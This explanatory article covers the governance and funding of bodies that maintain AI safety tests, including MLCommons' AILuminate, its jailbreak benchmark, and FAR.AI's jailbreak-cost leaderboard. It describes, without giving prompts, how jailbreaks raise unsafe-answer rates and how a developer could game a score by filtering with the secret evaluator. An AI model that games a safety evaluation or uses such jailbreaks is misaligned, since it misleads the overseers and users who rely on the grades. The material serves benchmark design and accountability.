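# Governance of standards bodies that maintain AI safety tests

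## What an AI safety test suite is and who maintains one

An AI safety test suite is a standard test of whether an AI system behaves unsafely, for instance by helping someone plan a crime or encouraging self-harm. It consists of prompts or tasks, called items, and the rules, software and grading that turn a system's answers into a score. Researchers usually call it a safety benchmark. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks and defined the term for them as a standardised test of a system's "propensity to exhibit unsafe behavior".

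A test suite is maintained, unlike a dataset that someone publishes once alongside a paper. It needs maintenance because new models appear every few months, old test items end up in training data, and people's idea of what counts as hate speech changes. Makers of software libraries number their versions and post a notice when one goes out of date. Li and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks have no equivalent, so researchers keep citing them long after the conditions under which they were valid have changed. The interviewees who worked in industry also said that their own safety evaluations relied on internal tests, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to show how common that is, but a test suite needs an owner who replaces stale items, withdraws old versions and takes responsibility for the scores.

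### The parts of AILuminate

AILuminate is probably the best-documented suite of this kind. Its owner, MLCommons, is a nonprofit industry consortium that grew out of a community founded in 2018 to compare the speed of machine-learning systems. MLCommons issued a trial version, 0.5, in 2024. Its developers found faults that could give users a false sense of safety, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on repairing them. Version 1.0 followed in December 2024. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that the working group behind it drew on universities, civil society, and companies with their own AI products, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

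The suite tests a complete chatbot in one fixed configuration, including any filters around the language model. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls this the "system under test". If a developer changes the filters or the standing instructions, the result is a different system, and the old grade no longer applies to it.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) divides the suite into five parts, the first of which is a written assessment standard covering 12 categories of hazard. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property. The remaining two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context, since what is unacceptable in a product for children may be a wanted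 feature elsewhere. For each category, the standard defines which answers are acceptable and which are violating. With most crimes, an answer may describe the act but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The standard also guides the people who label answers by hand. For example, they are to judge the answer rather than the prompt, and to allow a fictional bank robber to speak in character.

Version 1.0 has 24,000 English prompts, which MLCommons bought from three main suppliers and split at random into two halves of 12,000, with 1,000 per category in each half. Developers may use one half, the practice set, to prepare. MLCommons publishes a tenth of it and supplies the rest on request. It keeps the other half, the hidden set, from developers and uses it for official scores. Because both halves come from the same pool, a system should score about the same on each. MLCommons also has a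 reserve set, from which it can replace hidden prompts that have been used too much. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something hazardous, and others imitate one who knows a few tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher. None imitate an expert attacker, and every test conversation ends after a single answer.

AILuminate relies on an evaluator model, an AI model that checks whether an answer breaks the rules of the standard, because having people read 12,000 answers per system would cost too much. The evaluator is an ensemble of several models, some of them open safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further on human labels. MLCommons tuned the ensemble to let few unsafe answers through, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their results. A developer who knew both could place the same ensemble as a filter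 in front of a chatbot, block whatever it flags and get a perfect score for a system that was still unsafe.

The fourth part is the grade. A system's score S is the percentage of its answers that the evaluator marks as violating:

S = (violating answers ÷ all answers) × 100%

MLCommons then divides this by the score of a reference system to get a ratio, S\* = S(system) ÷ S(reference). The reference score is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, which in version 1.0 means relatively open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Four of the five grades depend on this ratio, while the top grade has a fixed threshold. The last column of the table illustrates this with an invented reference system that gives 240 violating answers out of 12,000, or 2%.

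| Grade | Rule | Violating answers out of 12,000 (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S at most 0.1% | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | S\* at most 0.5 | 13 to 120 |
| Good | S\* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | S\* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | S\* of 3 or more | 720 or more |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as the better small open models of the day. The standard rises as those models improve, so a system that hasn't changed can drop a grade. The grade also does not measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request would score very well.

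The fifth part is infrastructure, both organisational and technical. The main software is ModelBench, an open-source harness (a program that sends items to a system and records its answers). MLCommons sets out four ways developers can use it. A demonstration test uses a tenth of the practice set and an offline practice test uses all of it, both with a freely available evaluator. An online practice test uses the secret evaluator, but developers may use the result only internally. The official test uses the hidden set and the secret evaluator, and is the only one that yields a grade developers may publish under the MLCommons name.

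### One item from submission to grade

Suppose the hidden set contained this item: "I have saved 8,000 dollars. Should I put all of it into my cousin's bakery?" It belongs to the specialised advice category, which covers financial, medical, legal and electoral matters. The item, the answer and the numbers that follow are invented.

A developer submits a chatbot for the official test. The harness sends it the question about the bakery, along with 11,999 others, and the chatbot replies that family bakeries hardly ever fail and that the user should go ahead. The harness passes the question and answer to the evaluator. Under the version 1.0 standard, financial advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, whether or not the advice is sound. This answer has no disclaimer, so the evaluator marks it as violating. The harness stores the verdict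 in the run's log and counts the verdicts once all the answers are in.

Suppose the chatbot gave 200 violating answers overall, against 240 for the reference system. The ratio is 0.83, so the overall grade is Good. In specialised advice, it gave 30 violating answers out of 1,000, against 20 for the reference system. That ratio is exactly 1.5, so its grade in that category is Fair. If the bakery answer had included a disclaimer, the count would have been 29, the ratio 1.45 and the category grade Good, with the overall grade unchanged.

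One answer, or one mistaken verdict by the evaluator, can thus change a category grade that sits on a boundary. The developer cannot tell which of the two happened, because MLCommons releases only the grade report after an official test and no log of individual items. A developer surprised by the grade can write to MLCommons, which offers to look into any large difference from the practice result.

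### What MLCommons has added since version 1.0

Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) stressed that developers still could not see the official prompts or the evaluator in advance. In May, MLCommons (2025) announced a trial of the test in Chinese and a partnership with the Indian trade association NASSCOM to develop one in Hindi. MLCommons now lists English, French and Chinese for the safety suite but offers public results only in English and French. It counts 109 models tested across the whole AILuminate family. Work on tests for images and AI agents is under way. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a Global Assurance Program, whose backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The program is meant to sell practice and official testing as a service and to condense the results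 into a risk label for non-specialist buyers.

The largest addition concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a system's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues published the first full results in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* in October 2026. They took 264 prompts from the practice set, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and tested them on eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. Then they rewrote the prompts using known jailbreak techniques and tested the systems again. They left out specialised advice, because a user who jailbreaks a chatbot is already ignoring its disclaimers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap.

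The average combines very different results across hazards and systems. The unsafe share rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell slightly for sexual content. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues do not yet know whether those systems recognised the attacks or simply failed to understand the garbled prompts. Some of the counts are also small. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three answers out of 192, from 24 prompts put to each of eight systems.

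The jailbreak benchmark uses a newer assessment standard, version 1.4. It replaces the single verdict on each answer with two marks from 0 to 2, one for how far the answer treats the hazardous act as acceptable and one for how far it helps a person carry it out. A 2 on either mark makes the answer violating in nine of the 11 categories; for privacy and sexual content, only the mark for practical help counts. An answer that condemns a crime but gives usable instructions for it therefore fails. The definition of "accessible" models has also changed, from those under 15 billion parameters to those with as many as 31 billion.

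### The bodies that write and run such tests

MLCommons is a consortium whose members, including companies and universities, pool money and staff. Its working groups settle technical questions by consensus. Other types of organizations do related work.

Formal standards organisations write documents that whole industries agree to follow. The best known are ISO and IEC, which run a joint committee on AI, and in Europe CEN and CENELEC. The joint committee's main AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, tells a company how to manage AI by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and documenting decisions. Private certification bodies, rather than ISO, carry out the audits, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test items or pass marks, and MLCommons sees its role as turning the broad objectives in such standards into measurements. MLCommons reports that two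 new ISO/IEC standards on AI testing cite its benchmarks as examples, and it is helping to draft another, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on what makes a benchmark good.

Governments have set up their own testing institutes. In the United States, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the government's main point of contact for companies that want their commercial systems tested. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, some before release, and publishes methods and findings through an open-source platform called Inspect. The institute cannot force a company or a government to act on its findings, as Marta Granados Hernández notes in an article for CEPA.

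Singapore's AI Verify Foundation is a nonprofit wholly owned by IMDA, the government agency for the country's digital sector. It develops open testing tools. It also helped MLCommons build AILuminate and leads its Chinese-language work.

Finally, some nonprofits and companies publish tests under their own name. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In October 2026, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have beneficial or harmful uses. Scale wrote the questions with CAISSI, so the test is not purely private. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale keeps the data out of circulation so that no model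 will have been exposed to the questions before being tested.

### Why secrecy helps and hurts

Scale AI's precaution is a response to contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Contamination can be accidental. MLCommons warns that prompts recorded during an online test can end up in later training data, which improves the model's responses to those prompts more than it improves the model's safety. Gaming is a broader term for raising a test score without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure. It doesn't require leaked test items, since a developer can raise a model's score by installing a copy of the evaluator as a filter without ever seeing the hidden set.

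Keeping the items and the evaluator secret is a defence against both, but it prevents outsiders from reading the test and finding its errors, such as a badly worded item, a category with gaps, or an evaluator that counts a polite refusal as compliance. For this reason some researchers insist on openness. JailbreakBench, an academic test, requires anyone who submits results to release the attack prompts as well, so that others can repeat the work. Maple and colleagues answer that developers can train against open prompts and tune their systems to an open evaluator, and that open jailbreaks also help attackers.

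Their own benchmark is partly public. The scoring rules, the evaluator's stages and its error rates are published, but only authorised auditors and researchers can see the attack prompts, the evaluator's component models and its thresholds. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

In published checks against human labels, the evaluator passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. An evaluator with those error rates should report at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe, even if every answer were safe, but the benchmark reported 18.65%. The error rates therefore cannot hold for the answers in the actual run. The 859 answers that people labelled were most likely harder to judge than the usual ones, which would include many plain refusals. An outsider can find the discrepancy from the published figures, but resolving it would require the answers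 and the evaluator, which MLCommons has good reasons not to release.

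## Choosing the type of body and dividing its duties

Keeping a test suite in use involves four duties: writing the standard, meaning the rules that define a pass; holding the test items and keeping the hidden set secret; running the test on a system and reporting the result; and accrediting the testers, which means checking that they are competent and impartial. One organisation can take on all four duties, or several can share them.

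Several bodies share the duties in certifying companies' AI management. ISO and IEC wrote the standard, ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, Britain's national standards body, audits companies against it and issues certificates. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has accredited BSI for that work, using another standard to check its competence and impartiality. Nobody has to hold test items, because ISO/IEC 42001 has none. MLCommons, by contrast, keeps most of the duties itself. It wrote the AILuminate assessment standard, holds the hidden set, runs the official test and decides which auditors may see its jailbreak prompts.

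### When one organisation has all four duties

The invented chatbot described earlier missed a Good grade for specialised advice by one answer. If its developer thinks the evaluator made a mistake, it can complain only to MLCommons, which wrote the rule, tuned the evaluator, ran the test and would also judge the complaint. MLCommons may well judge it fairly, but outsiders couldn't check because they don't have the log of answers.

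Mistakes in the rules are also harder to find when one organisation does everything itself, because it can build the same mistake into the test items, the evaluator and its own audit without noticing. A separate tester has to apply the written standard to real products, and would probably object to a rule that made no sense in practice.

A body that earns its income by selling tests may lose customers if its standard is much stricter than a rival's. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that a "pay-for-play business" will always look partial, and that accreditors therefore have to oversee the testers. Fathom adds that AI assurance has no shared definition of independence or of a conflict of interest. The people it quotes work in assurance and would gain from an official seal of competence, so their enthusiasm for accreditation is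 unsurprising, but the conflict they describe is real. BSI reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that many of the services come from AI developers.

Established bodies combine duties too. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that BSI announced in October 2026, one of which tests finished chatbots for correct answers and toxic language. BSI also convenes experts to write standards and certifies companies, in addition to selling tests. CREST accredits cybersecurity firms and writes the standards it uses to accredit them, including the optional AI requirements that Poireault (2026) covers in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. Combining these duties creates an opportunity for bias at both bodies, but it is not evidence that either is biased.

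### What it costs to divide them

Dividing the duties among several organisations creates more places where test items can leak. Suppose any organisation with a copy of the hidden set has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. If ten accredited testers each have a copy and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A single leak spoils the items for all ten. The holder could keep the only copy and run every official test itself, but then one organisation would again be responsible for both holding the items and testing.

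Testers may also disagree, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Suppose one tester counts 29 violating answers in an AILuminate category and another counts 31, while the reference system gives 20 (all invented numbers). The ratios are 1.45 and 1.55, so one tester reports Good and the other Fair. Somebody then has to decide which result stands, or require several runs and average them. Faulty items also cause delay, because the tester has to tell the holder, who may need the standard's writers to interpret their rule before the other testers can drop the item.

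The drawbacks of separation differ among the four duties. Separating the holder from the tester has a serious drawback because it spreads copies of the test items. Separating the accreditor has smaller drawbacks, since an accreditor can examine a tester's staff, procedures and finances without keeping the hidden set. Having a separate accreditor also addresses the worst conflict of interest, a tester vouching for itself.

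### How a formal standard wins approval

A formal standard goes through several rounds of comment before anyone can use it. At ISO and IEC, members accept a proposal, experts draft the text and their committee comments on it. National members then vote on the draft, and each country has one vote. Roberts and Ziosi say in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months.

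CEN and CENELEC, which write standards for the EU's AI Act, follow a similar process. Experts prepare a draft, their working group comments on it, and national members and other interested groups respond through a public enquiry. A formal vote normally follows. For the standard to have legal effect, the European Commission must then assess whether it matches the Act and submit a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

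The first AI Act standard to complete this route was EN 18286, on quality management at companies that provide high-risk AI systems. Slides published by the Council of the EU show that the Commission requested the AI Act standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and the Commission issued a new request with a later deadline. The public enquiry on EN 18286 began after October 2025. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard's online record, shows that the formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October. The process took 41 months from the first request, including about three after adoption.

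The AI committee's size accounts for some of the delay. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reports that around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's four-day meeting in November 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures with the aim of having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version. An objection raised in the enquiry may therefore not change the text that companies first have to work with.

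EN 18286 also covers much less than a test suite does. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A company could follow all of it without learning how often its chatbot encourages self-harm. ISO/IEC 42119, the international series on AI testing, is closer to a test suite, but even its part on benchmarks doesn't include a benchmark, so someone else has to write one.

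A consortium can move faster than ISO. MLCommons was using version 1.4 of its assessment standard within 22 months of publishing AILuminate 1.0, a shorter period than ISO's middle development time for one standard.

### Should formal bodies leave the frontier to others?

Roberts and Ziosi, at Oxford, conclude from such differences in speed that formal bodies should standardise well-established ("trailing-edge") matters and leave "leading-edge" technical work to specialised partners. They base this on 50 interviews with people who write, use or compete with formal standards.

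Roberts and Ziosi argue that an AI standard can't be as complete as one for shipping containers, because test methods change faster than a large committee can agree on them. A container standard can give all the dimensions and performance requirements a manufacturer needs to build and test a container, but AI companies also need detailed specifications to supplement the standard. Formal bodies are poorly suited to writing these, but they have a strong reputation with governments, established links to certification and wide membership. The ISO/IEC committee on AI, for example, has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Roberts and Ziosi would therefore have formal bodies write general rules for processes and management, while consortia and government institutes supply the tests. Formal ties between the two groups would discourage companies from choosing whichever rules are easiest. MLCommons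 already has such a tie to the ISO/IEC committee, but the government institutes' links looked weak.

Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives. One is to let new organisations replace the formal bodies, as happened with the internet, where engineers bypassed ISO and set up their own group. But internet companies needed shared protocols for their products to work. A chatbot works without any shared safety test, so its maker has less reason to help write a strict one, and pressure from governments matters more. The other is to speed up the formal bodies. ISO and IEC already allow outside organisations to submit finished specifications for approval, but Roberts and Ziosi think that this is still too slow for AI, and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own preferences adopted.

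The European record partly supports them. CEN and CENELEC did finish a management standard first. But it took more than three years, even though quality management is a very settled subject, so formal bodies are slow even when the work is far from the frontier. The interviews are also narrower than the conclusion, because they concerned fairness in language models, a subject on which countries disagree. One interviewee noted that a US rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in the UK. Governments probably agree more about nerve gas, so the interviews may overstate how hard it would be to reach consensus on some safety tests. They are a better guide to how hard it would be for tests that cover hate speech and defamation.

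The main objection concerns legitimacy, because the lower layer, which Roberts and Ziosi treat as technical, often involves political choices. Under AILuminate 1.0, a chatbot could give unsound financial advice and still pass if it added a disclaimer. A consortium made that decision about consumer protection. Hennessy and Mügge argue in *European standardization in flux* that standards become political once their writers turn an idea such as discrimination or safety into something concrete. A public enquiry would give consumer groups a chance to object to the disclaimer rule, and a national vote would oblige governments' standards bodies to take a position. A consortium may consult outsiders, but it can choose which ones to consult and when to stop.

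Formal bodies don't always live up to this ideal either. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted Big Tech's full-time representatives with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours a week. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, concerned the lack of public access to the AI committee's agendas and minutes. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to act in November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission had intervened in AI working groups to an exceptional degree, especially over fundamental rights, and warn that such control could damage the legitimacy of European standards. Much of their evidence comes from off-the-record conversations, which readers can't check.

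The gap in due process is therefore smaller than it looks from the formal rules, but it remains. The person who couldn't see the committee's minutes could complain to a public official, while someone shut out of an MLCommons working group has nowhere comparable to complain. A sensible version of the Oxford division would leave test items, evaluators and software to specialised partners and have a formal or public body decide which answers are unacceptable. That body could also require the partners to announce changes, hear objections and give reasons.

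### Singapore's accredited testers and FAR.AI's own standard

Singapore has concentrated on accreditation. On 18 May 2026, its digital minister announced a programme under which the AI Verify Foundation will accredit private firms that test generative AI applications. The foundation planned to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. According to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, it will check each firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity, and whether the firm can do what it advertises. To assess competence, the foundation will use guidelines such as a testing kit from its owner, IMDA. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

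The programme grew out of a trial that tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The programme has no common hidden test set. In The Straits Times's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, says that many testers only run public benchmarks or generic jailbreaks, and that proper testing has to fit the application. Tailored tests help a hospital assess its own chatbot, but they make it hard to compare that chatbot with one that another firm has tested. Because accreditation is free, the foundation doesn't depend on fees from the testers it judges, although the testers still depend on their clients. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, so it promotes the firms it has to police.

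FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, did not use a committee to set its standard. In July 2026 it published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines attacks that a leading model should withstand. Version 1.0 covers popular jailbreak techniques and methods for combining them. FAR.AI included only attacks that developers already defend against in working products, so no company can claim that the standard is impossible to meet.

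FAR.AI also built the attacks and ran the tests. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000.

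A formal committee would probably not have produced FAR.AI's standard so soon, and someone needed to start. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* describes a field with no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. FAR.AI sent its findings to the companies before publication so that the companies could correct errors, which is a modest form of due process. But FAR.AI has three of the four duties, and no accreditor oversees it. Its standard also depends on what developers already do, so if all of them had neglected some attack, a model could meet the standard and still be vulnerable to that attack. FAR.AI says that passing does not make a model secure.

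### When a law or a buyer relies on a pass

A voluntary test mostly affects reputation, but under Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, authorities must presume that a system meeting a harmonised standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption begins only when the Official Journal cites them. The Commission's review before citation matters because, as Adam Leon Smith observes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". The presumption is also limited in scope. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that EN 18286 gives it only for Article 17, on quality management.

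Keeping test items secret is harder to defend when the law relies on them. Euronews (2024) reported that the EU's highest court had found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, despite copyright. If a harmonised standard included a hidden set of test items, developers could argue that they have a right to read them. The ruling concerned standards, not test items, so the outcome is uncertain. Putting the rules in the public standard and leaving the items with a separate holder would be safer. A law can still regulate how the holder maintains the items, as China's rules on refreshing test questions do.

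Late standards can delay legal duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards as one reason compliance became more burdensome than expected. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if more standards arrive late.

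Buyers can give a test similar weight without any law. FAR.AI suggests governments make its standard a condition of public purchasing. If a city bought only chatbots with at least a Good grade for specialised advice, a single mistaken verdict could decide the contract for a chatbot on the boundary between Good and Fair. A test used this way needs repeat runs, an appeal to somebody other than the tester, and clear liability. Fathom describes the question of who pays when an approved system causes harm as almost entirely unresolved. Singapore's foundation leaves the remaining risk with the buyer and warns that accredited testing does not cover later changes to a system.

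Each type of body suits some of the four duties better than others:

| Type of body | Duties it suits | Duties to give to others |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards organisation, such as ISO or CEN | Writing general rules, definitions of unacceptable answers and requirements for testers | Holding items and running tests |
| Industry consortium, such as MLCommons | Writing detailed tests, holding items and running official tests | Accrediting testers and judging appeals against its own results |
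| Government testing institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Holding items on sensitive hazards and running those tests | Accrediting its own work |
| Accreditor, such as UKAS or the AI Verify Foundation | Accrediting testers | Running or selling tests |
| Research nonprofit, such as FAR.AI | Writing and running early tests for new hazards | Setting a legal pass mark alone |
| Commercial testing firm, such as Vulcan | Running tests adapted to a particular product | Writing the standard and holding a shared hidden set |

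## Funding the body

Any organization that maintains a test suite needs money every year for staff, computing time, security and new test items. Funding can come from members, customers, governments, donors or the developers whose systems it tests. Any of these funders can stop paying, and most want something in return, even if only that the tests don't make them look bad.

### Dues and sponsorship

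MLCommons is a trade association under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. ProPublica's summary of its tax filings, *Mlcommons Association*, notes that gifts to it aren't tax-deductible. That makes it a poor fit for private donors, and MLCommons describes itself as member-funded.

MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists annual fees of $90,000 for a company with 500 or more employees and $18,000 for one with 10 to 499. Each company pays the same amount again on joining. The page also announces an increase from 1 June 2025, so members probably pay more now. Companies get a vote, as do academics, who join free. A large nonprofit or a government agency pays the full $90,000 but joins as an observer, without a vote. The AILuminate working group is open to non-members, so a consumer group can help write the test without paying, but it has no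 vote in MLCommons, which owns the test.

Other standards bodies sell influence more openly. DMTF, which writes standards for managing computer systems, lists three paid membership levels, at $32,000, $14,000 and $8,000 a year. According to DMTF, of these only the top level gives members the final vote on its publications and a role in setting its budget. If a safety-testing body did the same, a developer could buy a vote on the rules that determine whether its own chatbot passes.

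MLCommons has grown quickly on its members' money. Cause IQ lists income of $2.99 million for 2022, of which only $100,000 was contributions. The rest came under "program services", which can include dues. By 2024 income had reached $7.82 million. At the published rate, a large company's annual dues are just over 1% of that, so losing any one member would do little damage to its finances.

Sponsorship may be more concentrated. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* says the safety benchmarks would not exist without their sponsors, but doesn't state how much they gave. It also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose staff have worked on AILuminate. Without the amounts, outsiders can't tell how much of the AILuminate budget depends on companies whose chatbots it grades. MLCommons supplies financial statements on written request, according to its 2024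 tax return as quoted by Siviq, but outsiders would need a figure for each sponsor rather than a total for the whole association.

Sponsors may want something other than a better grade. A developer may prefer rules that its products already meet, or a long delay before stricter rules begin. Some of the consulting firms in the working group sell advice on AI risk, so they gain if companies need help to pass the test.

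### Selling documents and tests

Formal standards organisations earn part of their income by selling copies of their standards. ISO charges around 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001. This income helps keep a body independent because it comes from thousands of buyers, none of whom can threaten the body by refusing to buy. But the body has to sell many copies. In an invented example, a body that kept $100 from each copy would have to sell 10,000 a year to raise $1 million. It would also have a reason to publish unnecessary new editions and to withhold the rules from people who won't pay.

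Sales are a poor source of income for a body that maintains a test suite. The hidden test set can't be sold, and MLCommons gives away its assessment standard, which lets outsiders criticise its definition of an unsafe answer. In Europe, the court ruling on free access to harmonised standards also makes income from sales less certain.

A body can charge for tests instead, as MLCommons plans to do through its Global Assurance Program. Its customers are then the companies under test, which want good results soon and can stop paying. If a body runs 100 official tests a year at $15,000 each, a developer that submits 20 versions of its products supplies a fifth of the $1.5 million in fees, perhaps without anyone planning it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that competition for such contracts can turn auditing into "rubber stamping", as they say happened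 in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

If the body charges the same fee for any result and collects it before the test, it can't earn more from that test by passing the system. It may still be lenient in the hope of repeat business. Fees also affect which systems get tested. A large developer can easily afford $15,000, but that fee may deter a university group that releases an open-weight model. The body can waive the fee for small developers if it has other income to cover the cost.

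### Public money

A government institute doesn't have to please customers, but it has to get its budget from politicians every year. The American centre, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That sum is a maximum. Congress agreed to "up to" $10 million for the centre and "no less than" $55 million for AI research at NIST, its parent agency, according to Federal Budget IQ.

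H.R. 9363 would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, expects the centre to need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount when the House science committee considered the bill in June, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee then approved the bill unanimously, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

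Even after Congress authorises money, it has to appropriate it in a separate spending bill, and it had passed none of its regular bills for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) describes a stopgap law that keeps military construction largely at 2026 levels until 11 December. The centre's funding hadn't risen either. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, still put it at $10 million a year. The Senate committee's report on the bill that covers NIST came out only on 12 November, according to Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the bill's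 recommended regular spending at about $81 billion. At its present size, the centre would account for roughly one dollar in 8,000 of that, which makes it easy to overlook.

The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. ABC News puts the budget of its American counterpart at about an eighth of that, so even the $20 million in H.R. 9363 would raise it to only about a quarter. Much of the money is needed for salaries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people who can test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre needs money to hire them for limited "tours of duty".

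More money wouldn't by itself make the centre independent, because a government, like a company, can want its testers to keep quiet, for instance when bad results would embarrass an industry it is promoting. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, though some people quoted in the same article expect closer ties to bring the centre more prominence and funding. The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It had no permanent head in November, after one director lost the job within days and the next resigned within months.

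A permanent basis in law would help somewhat. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports the sponsor's argument that each new administration shouldn't set up a new agency for the same work. A law could also require the centre to publish its methods and results, except for dangerous details. That would make it harder than it is now to silence the centre with an informal request. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A larger public tester may be good for everyone, but it is awkward for a company to be one of the main advocates for the budget of the body that tests it.

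### Philanthropy

Donors can fund tests that no company wants to pay for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) urges governments and philanthropists to pay for hidden test sets kept outside the leading laboratories, because public benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. RAND, which employs the researchers, does some of this testing and could benefit from the advice. It also publicly lists the donors to the centre that wrote the report and states that they have no influence over its findings, a practice that other bodies could easily copy.

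Grants usually last a few years and follow the donor's current interests. A foundation worried about engineered viruses may pay generously for biology test items and nothing for items on defamation. When its interests change, the biology items become outdated. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call such support unpredictable and too small for the job.

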